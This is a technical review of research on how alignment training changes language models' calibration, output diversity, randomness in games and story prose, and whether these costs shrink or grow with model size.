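Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration without listing possible answers, as a multiple-choice test does. They ran more than 650 evaluations of base and aligned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, from grade school, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share with the most common meaning. They also varied the format, asking for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of reasoning followed by an answer.

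When base models answered directly, in either a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error. In the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and others, by contrast, larger base models were better calibrated. One possible explanation is that small models are bad at connecting their knowledge to an arbitrary letter, as multiple choice requires, but the experiments did not test this.

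The researchers tested their explanation that a base model is calibrated when it can predict how its answers will be distributed. They attached small adapters to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained each adapter to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Models whose adapters predicted well were also better calibrated. This correlation covers only a few models and formats from one family, but it is consistent with the explanation, and the test does not use the correct answers.

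Many of the aligned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To look for an effect of scale, Nakkiran and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy, using accuracy in place of model size because developers often keep training details private. They also drew the line 1 − a, the limit on overconfidence for a model with accuracy a. Among the overconfident models, they saw little relation between error and accuracy beyond what this limit imposes. The calculation from the Gemma and Qwen results agrees, although it used different questions and a different measure of confidence.

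Accuracy is an imperfect substitute for size, because a recent small model can be more accurate than an old large one. The plot also mixes model families with different training recipes, so variation between developers could hide a steady improvement in calibration with size among one developer's models. The plot is better evidence against a strong general trend than against a weak one within a family.

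The limit depends on the test as much as on the model. Once a model answers 95% of a benchmark correctly, overconfidence can produce an ECE of at most about 0.05, and alignment will seem to no longer harm calibration. The harm can reappear on a harder set of questions, such as SimpleQA, whose compilers selected questions that were difficult for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. For the largest models, a low calibration error on an old benchmark may only mean that the benchmark has become too easy.

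On maths problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. For example, if that answer appeared in 30 of the 50 samples and was right 98% of the time, the model's confidence would be 60%, 38 points below its accuracy. Aligned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Where a model is underconfident, sharpening its distribution could improve calibration by raising confidence towards accuracy. Measurements on immediate answers may therefore be a poor guide to how alignment affects calibration in models that reason at length, where the effect could differ in direction as well as size.

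### Separating alignment training from the chat format

Aligned models normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, while base models receive plain text. Comparing the two can therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects by testing each aligned model with and without the template. It uses a small and a large model from each of three families and measures confidence by the probabilities the models assign to the answer letters on MMLU. The last column is again a calculation from the paper's results.

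| Model | Base ECE | Aligned ECE, plain text | Aligned ECE, chat template | Share of ceiling, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

On average, alignment training raised ECE by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027. Most of the increase therefore came from the training, and removing the template does not restore the model's original calibration. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with alignment and by a further 1.1 points with the template.

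Most of the drop in the tax from the smaller model to the larger again comes from accuracy. With the template, the tax falls from 0.10 to 0.05 in Llama, from 0.20 to 0.10 in Qwen and from 0.36 to 0.14 in Gemma. As a share of the ceiling, it falls by only 0.01, 0.08 and 0.05 respectively. The rest of the drop is consistent with a small benefit from size, which the results of Hu and colleagues do not show.

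The shares are approximate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering the confidence in all four options, for which the value at full certainty would be (1 − a)/2. Several of their results are well above that, so the table uses the ceiling for the top answer, 1 − a, which fits the numbers much better. (A share can slightly exceed 1 if a few answers given with low confidence turn out to be right.)

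The test also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the paper match multiples of 1/285 after rounding, which suggests 285 questions, or five from each MMLU subject. At that size, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Sampling noise could therefore explain the small differences between the shares, but not the large effect of alignment.

As on MMLU-Pro, Llama is the best calibrated of the aligned families. Calibration depends far more on model family than on size. In the chat format, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters changed Llama's share of the ceiling by 0.01, while the small Llama and the small Gemma differ by almost half the ceiling.

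### Does the probability still report a belief?

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that a model's answer probabilities mean different things before and after reward-based training. If a text is a quiz with an answer key, the probability a base model gives to "B" is in effect its estimate that B is correct. After reward-based training, that probability is how often the model will answer B, and the reward favours giving the likeliest answer every time, just as a student in an exam ticks the likeliest answer even when unsure. On this view, the post-trained GPT-4 may still be able to estimate as well as before how likely its answers are to be right, but the plot no longer measures that ability.

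The accuracy results fit this objection. GPT-4's exam average did not fall, and the Gemma and Qwen models lost at most a few points. A model that could no longer identify the most probable option should have done worse. *Probabilities of chat LLMs are miscalibrated but still predict correctness on multiple-choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) also provides evidence that the sharpened probabilities still contain information about which answers are right. Probabilities that are too high but still tend to be higher for right answers can be at least partly corrected by rescaling.

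However, the probabilities do not behave like a pure choice either. A model that always picked its best answer would be at the ceiling on every test. Gemma comes close, but the aligned Llama models reach about half the ceiling or less. Their probabilities are somewhere between a prediction and a decision, so nobody can interpret them as either without further tests. According to the theory, training that stops early or penalizes drifting from the reference model should produce this result.

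Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested calibration more directly, by showing the models each of the four options in turn and prompting them for their confidence in it. They measured this confidence in three ways: as the probability of the word "true" when the model judged whether the answer was true, as a percentage the model wrote, and as the model's choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". All six aligned models had a higher ECE than their bases with all three methods, with or without the chat template. This suggests that alignment affected the models' reports of confidence as well as how they choose answers.

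The true-or-false version does not fully answer the objection, because it is also a forced choice. A model rewarded for being right should say "true" whenever it considers the answer more likely true than false. When asked for a written percentage, however, a model that is 70% confident can write 70%. With this method, the average ECE was 0.61 for the aligned models in the chat format and 0.39 for the base models. Even the base models' error is large, so written percentages are a poor measure of confidence for both kinds of model. But the error was larger after alignment, and the explanation that models are choosing the best letter does not account for that increase.

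These direct questions also provide a separate check on the effect of size. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones, so exactly a quarter of the options are correct, however capable the model is. A model that expressed full confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.75 at any size, so rising accuracy on the quiz can no longer lower the ceiling. The table shows the calibration tax in the chat format, for the smaller and then the larger model of each family.

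| Source of the confidence | Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | Qwen3, 4B → 30B | Gemma 3, 4B → 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.36 → 0.14 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.04 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.63 → 0.28 |
| Written percentage | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.26 → 0.16 |
| Phrase | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.13 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.12 |

With letter probabilities, the tax shrinks with model size in all three families. With the other three methods, it shrinks only in Gemma and grows in Llama and Qwen, though Qwen's change on the "true" measure is tiny. The tax can grow even when the larger aligned model is better calibrated. In Llama, the ECE of the aligned model's written percentages fell from 0.51 to 0.41, but the base model's fell more, from 0.35 to 0.17. In Qwen, the aligned model got slightly worse while its base got better. Two sizes per family are too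 few to establish that the tax grows in general, but they do show that the apparent shrinkage depends on the method of measurement.

In a last experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether an aligned model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Its confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be its own, on average by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by written percentages and 27 when measured by phrases. The effect did not vary consistently with model size.

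The truth of an answer doesn't depend on who gave it, so an estimate of that truth should not change with the speaker. Assistants have a reputation for agreeing with their users, but a tendency to agree would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers. Part of the excess confidence therefore seems to come from the assistant's role, in which a helpful speaker stands by what it has said. This supports the objection that an aligned model's confidence is partly a way of behaving.

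Even if the knowledge behind the base model's probabilities survives alignment, neither the aligned model's letter probabilities nor its own statements reliably reflect it. Users have to recover it by rescaling the probabilities, changing how they ask, or going back to the base model. They can try the first two on a closed model only if the developer allows the access they need, and the third requires the developer to have released the base model.

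## Output diversity before and after alignment at different sizes

Larger aligned models look better calibrated mostly because they answer more questions correctly. Accuracy doesn't raise diversity scores in this way, and those scores give less support to the idea that large models escape the alignment tax. In a test of eight pairs of models, larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger aligned models wrote less varied ones. For random numbers and simple games, the trend with size depends on the post-training recipe. The largest models in these measurements have 72 billion parameters. Another comparison includes models of up to a trillion parameters, but it sampled its base and aligned models so differently that it reveals little about diversity.

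### Stories from models of half a billion to 72 billion parameters

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* compares base models with their official aligned versions in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5, 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1, 3, 8 and 70 billion). Every model wrote stories that begin "Once upon a time". The aligned models received this as an instruction, while the base models continued the phrase.

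A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including location, genre and imagery. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged the eight values.

In both families, entropy rose with size in the base models and fell with size in the aligned ones, so alignment removed more entropy from larger models. The paper plots these entropies without listing the values, but in models of 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters that the researchers trained themselves, SFT removed between 1.4 and 1.8 bits, equivalent to cutting the number of equally common labels to about a third.

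These results suggest that post-training acts more strongly on larger models, a possibility the theory left open. If post-training raised every model's probabilities to the same power, a base model with a more even spread of stories should usually keep a more even spread after alignment. The larger base models had the more even spread, but their aligned versions were the least varied. One possible reason is that larger models fit the post-training data more closely. In the researchers' own training runs, a closer fit went with less varied stories.

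Larger models might still be able to write varied stories if prompted differently. The researchers tested this with two alternatives to the plain request. In one, the model wrote down ideas before writing a story based on them. In the other, they asked it for 2, 8 or 32 stories in a single conversation, told it to make them different, and pooled the stories from all conversations before computing the entropy. Asking for several stories at once raised the entropy the most, but no method brought an aligned model up to the entropy of its base model.

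The downward trend also held under the alternatives, except when the aligned Llama models wrote several stories at once. Their entropy then stayed roughly constant from 1 to 70 billion parameters, though the tax still grew with size because the base models' entropy rose. Larger Llama models therefore seem to lose variety mainly between separate conversations, where they cannot see what they wrote before.

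The study covers four sizes in each of two model families, more than most studies of this kind. The agreement between the families makes a coincidence less likely, but it does not rule out that the alignment recipe differed between sizes. Separating the effects of size and recipe requires applying several recipes to the same base models.

### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four aligned versions of each. One is Meta's own release, which combines SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several generated answers for training). The other three come from Tulu 3, an openly documented recipe: a version after SFT, one after DPO, and the full version, which adds reinforcement learning.

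West and Potts used tasks whose rules determine the ideal distribution, so no judge model has to decide what counts as different. In the simplest task, the model had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, and they collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. Every aligned model favoured 7, and Meta's chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is 0 for perfectly even frequencies, the aligned models were at least about ten times as far from uniform as the base models. The 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than the 8-billion ones in every case, including among the base models.

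Raising the sampling temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, did not remove the base model's advantage. West and Potts raised it for the 8-billion-parameter aligned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers these models generated were still less uniform than the base model's, and much of the extra probability went to text that was not a valid answer.

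The games test whether a model can use randomness for a purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the probabilities of its next move. The program always played the move that beats the likeliest one. If a model plays its favourite move with probability p and divides the rest evenly, its expected score per round, as wins minus losses, is

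(1 − p)/2 − p = 0.5 − 1.5p

A random player has p = 1/3 and breaks even, while a completely predictable one loses every round. In hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The best possible score, 71.4 points, implies seven hiding places, since a random player would then escape six times in seven and be caught once.

The table gives the tax for each recipe, calculated from West and Potts's results. The tax on the games is in points, where 100 points is the difference between always breaking even and always losing. The last column gives the tax, measured by chi-squared divergence, on a variant of the number task in which the model wrote ten random numbers in a row. A negative value means the aligned model did better than its base.

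| Recipe | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B → 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B → 70B | Number sequences, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 15.3 → 35.1 | 46.8 → 89.0 | 101.2 → 14.4 |
| Tulu, SFT only | 3.8 → 6.3 | 52.0 → 44.8 | 38.4 → −7.4 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 13.3 → 19.0 | 83.8 → 81.2 | 86.9 → −6.3 |
| Tulu, full | 18.5 → 18.6 | 89.0 → 84.6 | 115.2 → −10.9 |

Under Meta's recipe, the tax roughly doubles with size in both games. In hide-and-seek, the program found Meta's aligned model in 57% of rounds at 8 billion parameters and 69% at 70 billion, while the rate for the base model fell from 33% to 25%. Under the full Tulu recipe, the tax barely changes with size in either game. The program found the larger Tulu model less often than the smaller one, but the rate for the base model fell by almost as much.

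Some of the smaller changes may be noise. If the 5,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors were independent, the change in the tax between sizes would have a standard error of a little over 2 points. The rise of almost 20 points under Meta's recipe far exceeds this, but the rise of 2.5 points for Tulu's SFT version could easily be due to chance. The size comparison also has a technical flaw, because West and Potts ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision and the smaller ones at full precision.

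The larger base model can also lose more points. The worst possible score in hide-and-seek is −100, so the greatest possible tax is 134 points for the smaller model and 151 for the larger one. Both recipes start from the same base models, but as model size increases, the tax as a share of this maximum rises from 35% to 59% under Meta's recipe and falls from 67% to 56% under the full Tulu recipe. In hide-and-seek, Meta's release was much less predictable than Tulu's at 8 billion parameters and slightly more predictable at 70 billion.

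The aligned models repeated numbers too rarely for their sequences to look random, at both sizes. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, but using the numbers evenly is not enough to make a sequence random. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about 6.8 different numbers on average, and therefore about three repeats. A sequence with no repeats should occur only once in about 650 attempts, but it was the most common kind from every aligned model at both sizes. Both base models most often produced three repeats, as random draws do.

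A model that avoids repeats uses the numbers evenly, because each sequence then contains ten of the eleven. People make the same mistake when they try to look random. Avoiding repeats improves the chi-squared score, so the negative values in the table aren't evidence of better randomness. They do show that the larger aligned models could cover nearly all the options when their earlier choices were in the context, much like the Llama models that wrote several stories in one conversation. A large aligned model may therefore work well for someone who wants a varied list, but there will be much less variety when someone asks for one item at a time or when many users each ask once.

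### The comparison that reaches a trillion parameters

A few developers have released base versions of much larger models. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, on mathematics and clinical calculations. With no worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Kimi-K2 scored 98.9% on the GSM8K maths problems and the aligned version scored 67.6%.

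These figures are pass@20, however, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right. Varied attempts raise this score, as they do in Anthropic's early programming tests, which also used repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of 20 will succeed 99% of the time when the attempts are independent, but only 20% of the time when they are all copies of each other. A large deficit in pass@20 could therefore be a sign of lost diversity.

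The sampling methods prevent that conclusion. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues took the 20 most likely first tokens and had the model continue each one with its most probable text, which guaranteed 20 different openings. They sampled the aligned models at a temperature of 0.05, which made repetition almost unavoidable because it in effect raises each token's probability to the twentieth power. A token with a probability of 0.4 would then appear only about once for every 3,300 appearances of a token with a probability of 0.6.

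The aligned models also had to return their reasoning and answer in a fixed data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the gap nearly disappeared. Kimi-K2 scored 97.9% before alignment and 95.8% after, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 97.1% and 95.8%. The aligned models could evidently solve almost all of the problems, so the earlier deficit came at least partly from how the researchers prompted the models.

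Even if the method did measure diversity, the results would not show a deficit that keeps growing with model size. Without worked examples, the deficit was about 30 points for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, 33 for Llama 3 with 70 billion, 27 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 31 for Kimi-K2. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the same sampling method on both kinds of model. Both versions of the largest models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, are public, so other researchers could repeat the story test on them and extend the measured trend to models more than ten times larger.

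### How much of a base model's variety is worth having

Base models produce a lot of varied nonsense, which can inflate their measured diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* acknowledges that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic, but it describes no step that removes them before the judge assigns its labels. A fairy tale that turned into an advertisement halfway through, for example, would probably add new labels for genre and location. A fairer measure would count only distinct valid answers.

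Counting only valid answers can change which model is more diverse. In *The Alignment Tax*, Qwen3-14B averages 9.26 distinct answers in ten samples before alignment and 3.58 after. If 30% of the base model's answers and 90% of the aligned model's are valid, and these rates also hold for distinct answers, the base model gives 2.8 distinct valid answers and the aligned model 3.2. Under the same assumption about distinct answers, the aligned model gives more valid ones whenever the base model's share of valid answers is less than 39% of the aligned model's share.

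The objection therefore weakens any claim about how much story diversity alignment removes, but it is a weaker challenge to the finding that this loss grows with model size. Larger base models write more coherent text, so if errors supplied most of the variety, base-model entropy should fall with size, but it rises. Errors probably inflate entropy most in the smallest base models, in which case removing them would lower the measured loss at small sizes and make its growth with size steeper.

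The trend among the aligned models is more open to another explanation. An aligned model with half a billion parameters still makes many mistakes, which could add to the variety of its stories, so part of the decline in variety at larger sizes may be a decline in mistakes. This is less plausible for the step from 14 to 72 billion parameters in Qwen, or from 8 to 70 billion in Llama, because the smaller model in each pair can already write a coherent short story. Counting the distinct valid stories at each size would show how much of the trend remains once mistakes are excluded.

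The objection mostly doesn't apply to West and Potts's results. They discarded numbers outside the permitted range, and every number within it is as good as any other. In the games, any legal move is valid, and predictable play directly lowers the score. Random choice is close to the best strategy against this opponent, even if a base model chooses randomly out of carelessness rather than strategy. However, the base models' prompts were worded slightly differently and lacked the chat format, which could account for part of the gap.

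Aligned models may also keep their variety but show more of it within a single answer and less across repeated answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on output variation, distinguishes between these two kinds of variety. Citing Lake and colleagues (2025) and others, it reports that current models tend to gather several viewpoints into one answer, which leaves less difference between answers.

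For example, a base model might answer a political question by giving one of five common views at random, for an entropy of 2.3 bits. An aligned model that sets out all five views every time would score 0 bits, even though each reader would learn more. For questions of opinion, low diversity between samples can therefore reflect a better answer. This cannot explain the results for single numbers or game moves, where each answer holds only one choice. It also explains little of the story results, since a short story normally has one setting and one main character. When the researchers asked for several stories in one conversation, which let the aligned models show variety within a response, the models were still less varied than their base models.

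For some questions, surveys show how varied the answers should be. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, built 169 tasks from ten sets of statistics on the US population, such as how many people of a given age have used marijuana. In one version of the test, they asked models whether a person of that age had ever used it, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with the survey. A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the real one, and 0 means it is no better than a simple rule such as giving every option equal probability.

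Plečko and colleagues found that alignment made little difference overall on this test, with some models getting worse and others better. If alignment always concentrated probability on one answer, it should have ruined performance, so this result is a counterexample to the idea that alignment harms every task with a spread of correct answers. But the models' scores were low, so they had little room to fall. The best averaged 22 on tasks with one background characteristic, such as age, and 17 on tasks with two to five.

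The scoring can also hide sharpening, because it never goes below 0. Suppose 30% of people in some group would answer "yes". A base model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 is further from the truth than an even guess, so it scores 0. If alignment raises that probability to 0.99, the score is still 0. The test can therefore detect distortion from alignment only if the base model's probabilities were reasonably close to the true ones.

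When the researchers asked the model for the probability itself, as a choice among 22 options from 0% to 100%, the best average scores rose to 41 and 33. A model can thus produce probabilities that reflect varied opinions or habits and still give nearly the same answer whenever someone asks it to choose. This loss of variety matters little to a user who wants a statistic, but it matters more to a researcher who uses repeated answers to simulate a population, because the simulated people would agree far too often.

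### How identical answers hide uncertainty

On factual questions, variety is useful as a warning but not in itself, since ten different answers to a question with one correct answer include at least nine wrong ones. A model that gives a different answer each time probably lacks the relevant knowledge. Several methods for detecting errors therefore sample a model repeatedly and treat high semantic entropy (wide variation in the meaning of its answers) as a sign that the answer is unreliable.

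Suppose a base model answers each of two questions ten times. On the first, nine answers are right and one differs, so the entropy over meanings is 0.47 bits. On the second, the answers divide into four meanings, with four, three, two and one answers, and the entropy is 1.85 bits. A user can see from the higher entropy that the second question deserves more caution. If alignment makes the model repeat its most likely answer ten times on both questions, both entropies are 0. The model may be right on the first and wrong on the second, but the user can no longer tell from the samples which one deserves more caution.

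Ten identical answers amount to 100% confidence, so a user who gets them is seeing the same overconfidence that calibration tests find. Drawing 100 samples instead of ten would hardly help, because the information is missing from the distribution itself.

*The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested the aligned Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The model answered each of 790 questions ten times at temperature 1. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one class. Among the first 200 questions, this happened on 28.5% with the aligned model and 1.0% with its base model.

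The preprint evaluates error detection with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On questions where all ten answers fall into one class, semantic entropy scores exactly 0.5 because every such question has the same entropy. The method could still work overall, since a model could be right more often on questions where its answers agree. However, versions that use a separate language model to compare meanings scored only 0.50 to 0.51 on a set of 200 questions that included those with differing answers.

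Alignment may not be the only cause of that poor result. TruthfulQA focuses on mistakes that are common in human writing, and a base model that has absorbed a popular misconception could also repeat it consistently. Qwen3-14B gave uniform answers much more often after alignment than before, but measuring how much error detection suffered would also require the base model's AUROC on the same questions.

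The 40% figure is uncertain. The preprint groups answers by how many pairs of adjacent letters they share, and a stricter or looser threshold changes the share of uniform questions to 55% or 28%. Grouping answers by a numerical representation of their meaning gives 79%. The share also varies with answer length. On a set of 50 questions, it fell from 32% when answers stopped at 40 tokens to 8% at 200 tokens, although the abstract reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on a larger set. In another test with 50 questions and five samples each, 38% of questions still had uniform answers even at a temperature of 1.5.

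Even when a model's sampled answers all agree, its token probabilities can still indicate that the answer may be wrong. The preprint therefore also measures token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token while the model writes a single answer. On the questions with uniform answers, token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.60, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on. One reason may be that it mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model that assigns similar probabilities to "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" has a high token entropy even though both sentences give the same answer.

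Token entropy did better on GSM8K, where its highest value within an answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.72. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But longer solutions were more often wrong, and answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.85. Keeping the shortest half raised accuracy to 96.0%, and entropy did not improve error detection beyond what length achieved.

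It is not yet clear whether uncertainty is harder to detect in larger models. In the preprint, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave uniform answers on 5.5% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 1.0% and Qwen3-14B on 28.5%, but these models differ in developer as well as size. The only comparison within one family is for token entropy, whose AUROC across TruthfulQA was 0.54 for the aligned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.49 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Both are close to chance, and the preprint's other estimates for token entropy across the same benchmark reach 0.60 when a different model judges which answers are correct.

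## Stories, poems and prose style before and after alignment

The variety of a model's stories and the style of its prose need separate measurements, because a model could tell a new story every time and still write in clichés. Measurements of style provide the best evidence so far that a drawback of alignment shrinks as models get larger. In one model family, alignment makes the next sentence of a story much more predictable at 7 billion parameters but only slightly more predictable at 32 billion. The trend is less clear in other families, and comparisons of poems and of grammar still find differences between base and aligned models at 70 and 405 billion parameters.

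### Predicting the next sentence

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Peiqi Sui compares sentences from human-written stories with sentences that models write in their place. For each sentence, a model reads the whole story up to that point, writes a continuation with the same number of tokens as the original, and then scores both versions. About 9,000 pairs come from stories in *The New Yorker* and 23,000 from Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops.

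The score is the average surprisal per token, −ln P(token | story so far), measured in nats. A token with 50% probability has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with 5% probability has 3.0. Sui divides the score of the author's sentence by that of the model's own, so a ratio of 2 means that the author's sentence has twice the average surprisal per token.

Every model Sui tested, including the base models, has a median ratio above 2. Among base models, the ratio differs by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest members of a family, so larger base models are no closer to human writers on this measure. Alignment usually raises the ratio, which moves models further from human writers. In the OLMo-2 family of open models, the increase shrinks from 38% at 7 billion parameters to 8% at 32 billion.

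Surprisal also depends on how rare an author's words are, so Sui adds a second measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI). It averages the following difference over the tokens of a sentence:

ln P(token | story so far) − ln P(token | earlier tokens of the same sentence)

A high PMI means that the story makes the sentence much easier to predict. A rare word lowers the sentence's probability both with and without the story, so its rarity largely cancels. For every model, the authors' sentences have lower PMI than the model's own, which suggests that the models stay closer to what the story makes likely.

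The table gives the *New Yorker* results for the three model families that Sui tested at several sizes. Arrows run from the base model to the aligned one. The third and fifth columns are calculated from the published medians. A negative number in the last column means that alignment brought the model closer to the authors.

| Model | Author's surprisal ÷ model's | Increase | Surprisal of the model's own sentences | Widening of the PMI gap |
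|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.18 → 3.01 | 0.83 | 1.11 → 0.91 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 2.19 → 2.48 | 0.29 | 1.07 → 0.98 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 2.15 → 2.32 | 0.17 | 1.04 → 0.97 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 2.20 → 3.30 | 1.10 | 1.16 → 0.91 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2.15 → 2.99 | 0.84 | 1.09 → 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.21 → 3.90 | 1.69 | 1.14 → 0.76 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.15 → 3.29 | 1.14 | 1.11 → 0.81 | −0.04 |
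| Gemma-3 27B | 2.33 → 3.60 | 1.27 | 0.99 → 0.74 | 0.16 |

Sui writes that the increase shrinks steadily with model size in OLMo-3 and Gemma-3, as it does in OLMo-2. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, too few to show whether a decline is steady. In Gemma-3, the increase falls from 1.69 to 1.14 and then rises to 1.27, and the workshop stories show the same pattern (1.68, 1.13 and 1.32). Sui repeats the claim in an appendix on scaling, but the tests there compare only the smallest and largest model of each family. Sui also concedes in the appendix that Gemma's aligned ratios fall and then rise, and that the evidence supports only a decline between the smallest and largest models.

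The PMI results are a bigger problem for the claim, because Sui considers PMI better evidence than the surprisal ratio. In both OLMo families, alignment widens the PMI gap less in larger models. In Gemma-3, however, the alignment tax on PMI grows with size. Alignment narrows the gap at 4 and 12 billion parameters and widens it at 27 billion. On the workshop stories, the gap narrows by 0.06 at 4 billion, hardly changes at 12 billion and widens by 0.21 at 27 billion. The appendix lists several exceptions to the general trend but does not include this one.

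A variant called conditional PMI gives a different pattern again. The tax shrinks in OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 but, as Sui acknowledges, grows from 0.06 to 0.52 in OLMo-3. This measure is hard to interpret because it includes the second term of the formula only for tokens whose surprisal exceeds 2 nats. A token's contribution therefore jumps when its surprisal crosses that threshold, and alignment changes how many tokens cross it.

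### Models scoring their own sentences

A model tends to assign high probability to sentences it generated itself. To measure this effect, Sui had an aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama model score the continuations of four other aligned models. Their ratios on *The New Yorker* fell from between 3.3 and 3.9 to between 1.02 and 1.14, so most of the gap between authors and models had come from the models scoring their own output.

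Sui argues that PMI avoids this bias by subtracting one of the model's predictions from another. But the model draws its sentence from its predictions given the story, so it tends to pick tokens that the story makes more likely. On average, the PMI of its own text is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions with and without the story, which is never negative, whereas the PMI of an author's sentence can be negative even on average. With Llama as the scorer, the PMI gap shrank to between a fifth and a third of its former size.

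Two of the four rescored models were Gemmas, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. When each scored its own sentences, the larger one looked much closer to the authors, at 3.29 against 3.90. When Llama scored them, both models' sentences had the same average surprisal, 2.74 nats, and the larger model's PMI gap was slightly wider. This check included no base models, so it cannot show how the alignment tax changes with size. It does cast doubt on whether the larger Gemma's prose is less predictable than the smaller one's to other models.

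Sui defends self-scoring by arguing that it shows what post-training did to a model's own distribution. This is a good argument for one column of the table, the average surprisal of a model's own samples, which estimates the entropy of its distribution over the next sentence without requiring human text. By this measure the tax does shrink in every family: from 0.20 to 0.09 to 0.07 nats in OLMo-2, from 0.25 to 0.21 in OLMo-3, and from 0.38 to 0.30 to 0.25 in Gemma-3. The workshop stories show the same trend.

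However, only the aligned OLMo-2 models become less predictable as they get larger. The aligned Gemma models show no consistent trend, at 0.76, 0.81 and 0.74 nats, and the larger aligned OLMo-3 is slightly more predictable than the smaller one. In those two families, the tax shrinks because the larger base models are more predictable, which brings them closer to their aligned versions.

The developer matters more than model size here, as it did for calibration. Alignment cut entropy by a third in the smallest Gemma, but raised it slightly in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (from 1.10 to 1.21 nats) and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small (from 1.06 to 1.10). The surprisal ratios of Llama and Mistral hardly changed. Sui suggests that Gemma's rigidity may come from distillation from larger models.

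### Reasoning models and the quality of surprising prose

Some developers also release reasoning models, which they train further to work through a problem before answering. In OLMo-3, the reasoning models are closer to their base models than the ordinary aligned models are. At 7 billion parameters, the surprisal ratio is 2.20 for the base model, 3.30 for the ordinary aligned model and 2.74 for the reasoning model. At 32 billion, the ratios are 2.15, 2.99 and 2.78. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the reasoning model's ratio is no lower than the ordinary aligned model's (3.32 against 3.28).

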